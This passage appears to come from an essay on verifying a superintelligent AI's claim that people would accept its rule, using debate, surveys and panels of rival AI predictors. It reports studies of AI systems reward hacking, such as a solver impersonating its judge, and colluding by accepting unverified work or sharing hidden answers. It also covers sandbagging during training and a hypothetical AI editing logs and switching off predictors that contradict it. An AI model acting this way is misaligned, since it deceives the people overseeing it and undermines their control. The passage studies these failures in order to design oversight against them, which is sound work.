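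A superintelligent claimant might influence the people in the sample directly. Raising support from 45% to 51% means changing 1.8 million minds in a country of 30 million voters but only 60 in a sample of 1,000, which is much easier for anyone who can find out who was sampled. The government would therefore need to choose the sample secretly, after the claimant has committed to its prediction, and have people conduct the interviews through channels the claimant doesn't control.

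Secrecy wouldn't help if the claimant persuaded the whole country first. The survey would then correctly measure opinions that the claimant had produced, possibly by misleading people. Surveys from before the claimant's campaign would show how far opinion had moved, but not whether good arguments or manipulation had moved it. If the claimant already ran the phone network and the statistics office, the government might be unable to reach a sample of citizens without its help.

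## Does debate between predictors expose an error they share?

Debate is meant to draw more information from the predictors themselves by having them argue in front of a judge, whereas a survey brings in evidence from outside the panel. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided.

Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

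"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters recommend a holiday destination. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide who is right about this last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

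Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

### What the theory promises

Their mathematical argument replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one debater can show it a solution to check, it can also answer those in NP. Each further round of debate widens the class of questions it can answer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially too, perfect debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

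Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a count of prime numbers, and the same method could check a count of supporters. Suppose a defender claims that 18 million of a country's 30 million voters would accept AI-drafted laws. The defender must also say how many of those supporters are in each half of the electoral roll. If the total is too high, the count for at least one half must be too high, and a challenger picks that half. The defender then splits it again. After about 25 splits they are arguing about one voter, and the judge could refute the false total by interviewing only that person.

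This requires a challenger that knows how every voter would answer. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to match it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says it is tempting to conclude that people could supervise AI systems on all these problems, but argues that research on such supervision should start from how the systems learn.

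### When nobody can find the flaw

A challenger might know that a claim is false without knowing which part of it is false. For example, a quick test can show that a large number has factors, but nobody knows a quick way to find them if the number is the product of two large primes. A dishonest defender could claim that the number has no factors, divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. The challenger knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which to attack. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

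*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoided obfuscation but required debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that people could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge the last one. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimates are, provided it gets the direction right.

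Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is only 10 points off and the prover earns little. The estimator therefore no longer has to find the false claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can, on average, stop it from profiting from false arguments. An honest prover can win if it knows the answers to the smaller claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in their probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. (The original proof defined stability wrongly, and a version from July 2026 corrects it.)

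Narrow majorities are less stable. In their example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, so a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. This gives an instability of 4. For a majority share s, the formula is:

instability = s / (s − 0.5)

If 60% of districts support a proposal, the instability is 6, and if 51% do, it is 51. An honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as instability rises. If the debate goes through two levels of smaller claims, the guarantee is 1/64 at an instability of 4, 1/216 at 6 and about 1/133,000 at 51. When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim. Wrongly rejecting a claim is the safer error when an AI system seeks authority over people, but a real, narrow majority might go unproved.

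The method still needs outside evidence. People must judge the last claims correctly, and the guarantee against false arguments holds only on average over many questions. Training could correct an error that the prover and estimator share if people's judgements often exposed it. But nobody has a record of correct judgements about life under a superintelligence, so training can't correct a shared error on the question that matters most.

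### A debate about the 60%

Suppose a defender argues that 60% of people would accept AI-drafted laws, citing a survey in which 60% said yes. A challenger argues that fewer than half would. The challenger replies that the survey question was whether an AI should "help to draft" laws, not whether it should take over the job, and the judge can check this by reading the question.

The defender then points to a region that voted for a trial of AI-drafted laws. The challenger says voters there could end the trial after a year, but the national proposal has no end date. The judge can check this on the ballot paper.

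Finally, the challenger asks for the survey's results by age:

| | Share of respondents | Share of voters | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| 40 and over | 40% | 70% | 30% |

Overall support among the respondents is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60%. Weighting the age groups by their true proportions gives 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45%. The judge can do this calculation, which changes the result from a majority in favour to a majority against.

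The defender now argues that people will be content after ten years of better laws, and the challenger argues that they will resent having lost control. No survey or past vote can settle which of them is right. Irving and colleagues say that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin.

A detailed simulation could make the defender's case look stronger than it is. If it describes ten developments that lead to widespread contentment, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, every step is plausible but the chance of all ten is only 11%. The challenger could describe an equally plausible path to resentment. This might show that simulations can't answer the question, but Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a sound forecast.

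One proposal would have the judge reward a debater for successfully arguing that nobody knows the answer. A successful argument of this kind would be useful here because the claimant would have failed to show that people would accept its rule in the long term.

### Will the challenger speak up?

If the challenger notices that the survey has too many young people, it has a good reason to point this out, because that will probably win it the debate.

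If both predictors believe that the survey represents the voters, neither will mention age. They might not even disagree, since the original rules let both debaters give the same answer. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) proves in a mathematical model that when two debaters have identical training data, a method that uses only one system can do as well as debate. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) warns that when participants' answers are correlated, discussion can entrench their shared misconceptions.

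A challenger might also notice the error but keep quiet if it would gain more from the proposal passing than from winning the debate. As with the zero-sum scoring rules described earlier, making the predictors compete doesn't remove an outside interest they share. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that debate training can limit how often a model misbehaves, but only if the model doesn't deliberately underperform during training.

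The judge can't easily distinguish a challenger that shares the defender's error from one that detects the error but conceals it, because both might agree with the defender or raise only weak objections.

### What experiments have found

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, each by revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge. The judge was right 88.9% of the time when the two programs chose the six pixels it saw, compared with 59.4% when the six were chosen at random.

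*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from tests with written arguments. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a judge working alone and with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer. When the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat the judge working alone. So debate might help more when predictors disagree about survey data hidden from the judge than when they disagree about the future, which none of them can observe.

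Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite claims about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But there were only two possible answers, so 57.6% isn't far above guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

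*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy didn't help. These claims had factual answers, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cautions that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the main negative result for human judges. In the study, 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used longer arguments, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates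 that had swayed at least one AI judge. The effect might be smaller without that selection, but a superintelligent debater would probably know more effective tricks.

### Copies of one model, and related judges

Debate works best between equally strong systems, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The easiest way to match them is to use two copies of one model. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each copy see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. But copies are the most likely to share honest mistakes.

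In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model discuss questions without a judge. For comparison, each copy also reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds. Across three small open models, the rate of unanimous wrong answers was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after discussion than after thinking alone. Discussion improved accuracy by only about one point over a vote taken beforehand, and for one model even this gain was uncertain.

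After twelve rounds of discussion, the three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on questions where they had initially disagreed, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they worked alone. Letting predictors talk before they report can therefore remove what little independence they have. A judged debate might not fail in the same way, because these copies weren't competing to win.

The judge might share the error too. If so, a challenger that has found the truth must persuade a judge that already agrees with the defender. AI judges also tend to favour models that resemble them, as described earlier. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors were accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. This tendency would help a claimant.

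Carro and colleagues biased AI judges by putting a false belief in their instructions, then tested them before and after debates. Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from the same company as the debaters, was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. But GPT-5.2, from a third company, fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, so choosing an unrelated judge doesn't solve the problem. These judges may have been following their instructions rather than weighing the arguments.

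### Does it help to assign one predictor the opposing side?

Two predictors that share an error might still find it if one has to argue against the forecast. This could work even if the challenger would have made the same forecast. For example, the challenger might overlook the respondents' ages when asked for an estimate but check them when asked to find a flaw in the survey.

Some evidence suggests that debate can expose a shared error. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model solved coding and logic problems, the same model critiqued the solution, and a weaker model judged the result. Models that solved 60% to 74% of problems were right 76% to 91% of the time when checking solutions. A critic that approved everything would be right only about as often as the solver, so the improvement must come from catching wrong answers. A model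 acting as a critic can therefore notice mistakes that it makes as a solver.

Critics improved the judges' scores in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. In the coding tests, a second adviser who argued for a solution did not help as much as a critic. Critics didn't help in the other two pairings, where they were no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge often summarised their objections instead of checking them.

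The critics in this experiment were free to agree with the solution, so the experiment shows the value of checking answers, not of requiring critics to disagree. Most of the critics' mistakes were approvals of bad answers, and an error shared by the predictors would go undetected in the same way.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing compulsory opposition. The researchers trained one Gemini model to play both a solver and a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The critic earned points whenever the judge rejected a solution. When trained without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, even writing comments that impersonated the judge, and the solver's accuracy fell. The judge remained much more reliable when training included the critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with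 the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to have more trouble telling good arguments from merely persuasive ones when the question is subjective.

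A challenger assigned to argue against a forecast is useful only if it raises convincing objections more often when the forecast is wrong than when it is right. Suppose 30% of forecasts are wrong, and the challenger convinces the judge of a flaw in 60% of those but also in 20% of the correct ones. If it succeeds, the chance that the forecast is wrong rises to 56%. If it fails, the chance falls to 18%. But if it misses the same flaws as the predictors and convinces the judge 20% of the time whether the forecast is right or wrong, the chance stays at 30% whether it succeeds or fails. A government could measure these rates on proposals that people have already voted on, but it couldn't assume that they would be the same for forecasts of consent to rule by an AI.

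## What would make rival predictors work against one another?

A challenger in a debate is of little use if it makes the same mistake as the defender or gains from not pointing the mistake out. Whether either happens depends largely on who built the challenger, what it was trained on and who pays for it, and a government that sets up a panel of predictors can choose all of these. Nobody has tested such choices on forecasts of consent, so the evidence comes from AI agents that set prices or play games, and from human inspectors and expert witnesses.

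### Separate developers and funders

Buying predictors from rival companies does little to stop them from making the same unintentional mistakes, since mixing model families barely reduced false agreement in the earlier tests. It may do more to reduce tacit coordination. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model a quiz, put some of the answers in each copy's private notes and told the copies not to share them. All the copies could write on a public wiki, but it had no index, so a copy could read another's page only by guessing its exact title.

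In groups made up of copies of the same model, a copy correctly guessed a missing answer 17% of the time in groups of two and 56% of the time in groups of 128, averaged over five models. When the researchers mixed copies of a Qwen and a Gemma model, the rate fell below the weighted average of the two models' separate rates, because each model preferred its own titles. Predictors from different companies might therefore find it harder to settle on the same false figure, unless the claimant has already announced one. But few companies build the strongest models, so using several companies might mean the government has to accept weaker ones.

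Who pays rival predictors may matter as much as who builds them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for 233 of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other experts recheck 20% of the visits. In the second year, they also paid the more accurate auditors more.

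Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for one air pollutant fell just below the legal limit, but rechecks put only 19% there. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%, and plants also reduced their pollution. The researchers tested the changes together, so the effect of each is unknown.

Letting supporters and opponents of the proposal each hire their own predictors might not produce honest forecasts either. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports an experiment in which 108 psychologists and psychiatrists assessed the same offenders' files. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had. Paying a predictor's builders from a central fund avoids giving them a side to please.

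### Different data and different methods

Training predictors on different text should reduce shared errors if the text causes them. But each model would learn from less text, which could make it less accurate. Suppose this lowered the correlation between predictors' errors from 0.8 to 0.5 and raised each predictor's typical error from 6 points to 7. The average of five predictions would typically be off by 5.4 points instead of 5.5, so the government would gain almost no accuracy.

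A different method seems more promising. A statistical model can use a survey to estimate how opinion varies with age, education and region, then combine the estimates, weighting each group by its number of voters. The model isn't trained on fiction about being ruled by machines, and it has no interests that the proposal could serve, although the people who build it might. It needs a survey on a closely related question, and any errors in that survey will carry over to its predictions. In the Taiwanese and Lithuanian studies described earlier, statistical models did at least as well as language models.

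Mixing methods can also disrupt collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had AI agents set prices for competing sellers. Two copies of a language model pursuing long-term profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. When one copy was paired with a simpler program that learned by trial and error, prices were only 2% to 8% above that level. The researchers think this program couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. When a large language model was paired with a smaller one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level.

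### What should the predictors know about each other?

A ban on coordination isn't enough by itself. Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in groups of 16 copies, with and without a rule against sharing answers. The rule reduced sharing in eight of the models, but a Gemma model still got missing answers from other copies 73% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rule cut that rate from 55% to zero. The government should therefore also block the channels predictors could use to share answers, including any shared file or website they can write to.

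Isolated predictors can't correct one another. The government can avoid most of this problem by collecting sealed forecasts first and allowing debate afterwards. It would still have a record of what each predictor reported before the others could influence it.

It should also hide who else is on the panel. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, all but one of the models almost always chose the selfish option. When told how similar the other player was, six models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Some cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

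Cooperation was much harder with more than two players, which favours a larger panel. Keppo and colleagues found something similar with prices, though adding sellers didn't always lower them. Three sellers raised prices by 36%, more than two did, but five raised them by only 3%.

### One question or many?

Asking predictors only once removes the threat of later retaliation. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two agents told to care only about immediate profit charged roughly the competitive price, and pairing one of them with a patient agent cut the price increase from 22% to 10%. But Kundu and colleagues' models cooperated in a one-round game, so asking once doesn't rule out collusion between similar predictors.

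A single forecast, however, gives the government no record of which predictor is usually right. The government could instead ask about 20 proposals on the same day, using fresh copies of the predictors with no memory of earlier work, and reveal no results until all the forecasts are in. This would provide a record without letting the predictors retaliate between forecasts.

### Paying a predictor to find errors

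The government could also pay one predictor to look for flaws in the others' forecasts. In the debate experiments, critics caught some shared mistakes. But a critic paid only for objecting will rarely concede, so it should lose points for failed objections. If it gains 4 points when a survey confirms its objection and loses 1 when the survey refutes it, it gains on average by objecting only when its chance of being right is above 20%. Raising the penalty to 4 points raises that threshold to 50%.

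There also have to be consequences when the critic is right. In a second part of the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues more than doubled the number of government inspections. Inspectors cited more violations, but the regulator rarely imposed costly penalties, and pollution didn't fall significantly. A critic's report might be just as ineffective if nobody has to act on it.

### Which measures against cartels work on software?

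*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the measures governments use against cartels and considers how each might apply to AI agents. The measures are sanctions, leniency, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance, which includes keeping overseers separate from those they oversee. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

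Sanctions work on companies because a company that pays a fine this year still wants money next year. Punishing a model is harder because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, a developer could change a banned "Model A" slightly and release it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. Penalties should therefore fall on the model's owner.

Enforcement also matters more than the wording of a ban. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run competing firms. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% when a program monitored the market and applied penalties announced in advance. A written prohibition alone brought no reliable improvement.

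Under a leniency programme, the first member to report a cartel escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Suppose two companies' predictors are colluding. Each company expects to gain 100 and has a 10% chance of a fine of 500, so continuing is worth 50 on average if neither confesses. If one confesses first, both lose the gain and only the other is fined 500. If both confess at once, a coin toss decides who was first. Staying silent is then better than confessing only if the chance that the other confesses is below one in six.

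This race disappears if one company owns both predictors, because the company has nobody to distrust. Two copies of one model might also make the same choice about confessing. Idowu and colleagues warn that a model that learned to collude in training may have nothing to confess, because it may not represent what it is doing as collusion. Leniency therefore seems more useful for rival companies and their employees than for the software.

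Audits could work better on software than on people. Investigators can rerun a copy of a predictor on the same inputs with one detail changed, but they can't rerun a meeting between executives. They need the exact model and complete logs, and an owner with something to hide could alter both. The government should therefore keep its own copy of each predictor from the day the predictor makes its forecast.

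Market rules that discourage collusion would also work well for predictors. Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others before they can respond, and sealed forecasts would let a predictor depart from an agreed estimate in the same way. In 2016, the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop announcing future price increases that could help them coordinate. Similarly, the government could forbid the claimant to publish its own estimate before the panel reports, which would remove the obvious focal point of 60%. Neither measure helps if one owner can adjust every predictor in advance.

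All of these measures need someone to enforce them. Before a handover, that could be a court, a competition authority or an electoral commission with its own computers and staff. Afterwards, an AI that ran the country's data centres could edit the logs and retrain or switch off a predictor whose predictions contradicted its own. Fines would not deter it if it also controlled the treasury. The measures can therefore protect the decision to hand over power, but probably not later decisions about whether to take it back. For those, people would need something outside the AI's control, such as paper ballots and a term of office that only a vote can extend.

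### How to tell collusion from shared error

Suppose the five predictors estimate support at 60% on average. The government takes fresh copies, isolates them, tells them nothing about a panel and asks the same question. If they still average 60%, any mistake is probably a shared error. If they average 46%, something about the panel moved their reports by 14 points. The test works without knowing the true level of support, because the same predictors answer both times and their shared error cancels out.

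The government can then change one condition at a time. It could tell the predictors that others are answering, remove any benefit they would get if the proposal passed, or replace one of them with an unrelated predictor. A shared error should persist in the original predictors after each change, while collusion should often weaken. The government mustn't reveal the other forecasts during the test, because an honest predictor that learns that four others said 60% might sensibly move towards them.

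Collusion can continue after its cause is removed. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's work. The rules required them to reject any work without a complete log, but the logs were too long to send. Because the reward usually favoured acceptance, the agents began accepting summaries instead. Cahyono then told them the rewards had stopped. In pairs using three different models, both agents still accepted unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of later rounds.

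Replacing one agent after the rewards had stopped ended the joint violations, because the new agent always followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. If the rewards continued, collusion usually returned, even when the new agent was a different model. Wiping both agents' memories after the rewards had stopped ended the collusion every time.

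The tests should therefore use copies without any memory of the panel. Even this wouldn't remove a habit that training had built into the model. Cahyono's agents also seem to have come to believe that a summary was good enough. Collusion can thus turn into a sincere shared error, which may need a different remedy. When Cahyono made it possible to send complete logs, the agents went back to rejecting faulty work almost every time.

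Testing predictors in isolation can also miss tacit coordination, since a predictor that guesses it is on a panel might report 60% even when alone. It might also recognise the test and behave honestly until it is on the real panel. So a change in the answers is good evidence of something other than shared error, but unchanged answers don't prove honesty.

Programs that look for signs of collusion can be unreliable. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), detectors that examined models' internal activity mostly responded to an agent having been told to collude, even if it had refused. Detectors can also seem more accurate than they are if researchers test them after the agents have voted, because the votes reveal whether they colluded. Detectors that read only public messages miss anything the agents don't say publicly.

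In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) instead rewords a message and checks whether its intended recipient reacts differently from an uninvolved copy in the same position. This can reveal a private code hidden in the wording, but not coordination that arises only because agents have the same incentives, as might happen on a panel that benefits from the proposal.

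### A panel for the AI-drafted laws

Suppose an independent office with members from both government and opposition sets up the panel. It tests the candidate predictors on past votes they haven't seen. It then picks four language models at random from those that pass, excluding any whose owner has a stake in the claimant. The fifth predictor is a statistical model.

| Predictor | Supplier | What it may see before forecasting |
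|---|---|---|
| Three language models | Three separate companies | Full text of the proposals and public information |
| One language model, later the critic | A fourth company | The same |
| Statistical model | The national statistics office | The same, plus the census and surveys on related questions |

The office pays every supplier the same fee from a central fund, plus a bonus for accuracy. The predictors can't contact one another, and nobody tells them who else is on the panel or what the claimant has forecast. They estimate support for 20 proposals, including the one to let the AI draft the laws, and seal their reports.

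The government then surveys 1,000 randomly chosen people about the AI-drafted laws and four other proposals drawn by lot. Each predictor's bonus shrinks with the square of the gap between its forecast and the survey result. Scoring by squared error allows the arbitrage described earlier, but predictors would have to find one another and share the gains without the office noticing.

Once the office opens the reports, the critic sees everyone's forecasts and reasons and can win the reward for finding errors. Anyone else can win it too, in case the critic is part of a coalition. If any report puts support for AI-drafted laws below 50%, or any two differ by more than 10 points, the office publishes the reasons and orders a second survey with different interviewers. The office doesn't reject the proposal because of one low report, since that would give every supplier a veto.

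If all five predictors put support above 50% and the survey also finds majority support, the government may hold a vote. Unanimous predictions prove only that a vote is worth holding, and the AI gets no authority unless it wins that vote.

Some false alarms are inevitable. Suppose each language model has a typical error of 6 points, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, and the statistical model has an independent error of 5 points. If true support is 60%, at least one report will fall below 50% about one time in eight. Each false alarm would require a second survey and cause some delay for the government.

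### Trying to break it

Suppose true support is 45%, and the language models' training text makes all four overstate it by 15 points on top of their usual errors. The statistical model would still estimate support below 50% about 84% of the time, which triggers the second survey. If the fifth predictor were another language model with the same bias, the panel would trigger the second survey only 11% of the time.

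The statistical model also fails if its surveys reached mostly enthusiasts. All five predictors might then report about 60%, and the new surveys could have the same bias if the same kinds of people refused to answer. The government would hold the vote and the proposal would lose, which would be expensive and embarrassing but would not leave people with a lawmaker they had refused.

Suppose the predictors know that support is about 45%, but three of the language models collude and report 60%. If the other two reports are 45%, the panel's average is 54% and its median is 60%, so a panel that relied on either would give the wrong answer. Under the rule about low reports, the coalition avoids a second survey only if the other two predictors both overestimate support by at least 5 points. With the typical errors assumed above, that happens about 3% of the time. If the statistics office took the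 place of one of the colluding models, the two predictors outside the coalition would be language models with correlated errors, and the probability would rise to 13%.

The coalition might do better if it could talk to the honest predictors. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, treats who can message whom as a factor in how far a coalition can sway a group. Sealed reports prevent the coalition from talking to the honest predictors before the forecast, but it could still mislead the judges of the debate that follows.

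A sponsor who wants the proposal to pass may not need any predictor to lie. Suppose true support is 45%, and the sponsor asks 40 honest predictors for estimates and appoints the five who give the highest. Each predictor has a typical error of 6 points, and the part of the error they all share happens to be zero. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the five chosen estimates would average about 49%. If the correlation is 0.4, they would average about 52% and typically range from 51% to 55%.

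The more the candidate predictors differ, the more a sponsor gains by choosing among them, and the five it chooses look like an independent panel in close agreement. Tests for collusion would find nothing, because each predictor would give the same answer if asked alone. Drawing the panel by lot prevents this. The office also has to fix in advance the question's wording and how many times it asks each predictor, or the sponsor could keep rewording the question until the answers suited it.

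A determined sponsor would then try to control who enters the draw. If it secretly owned 30 of the 40 candidates, it would own all four language models on the panel 30% of the time. Entering each owner only once would solve this, if the office can find out who owns what.
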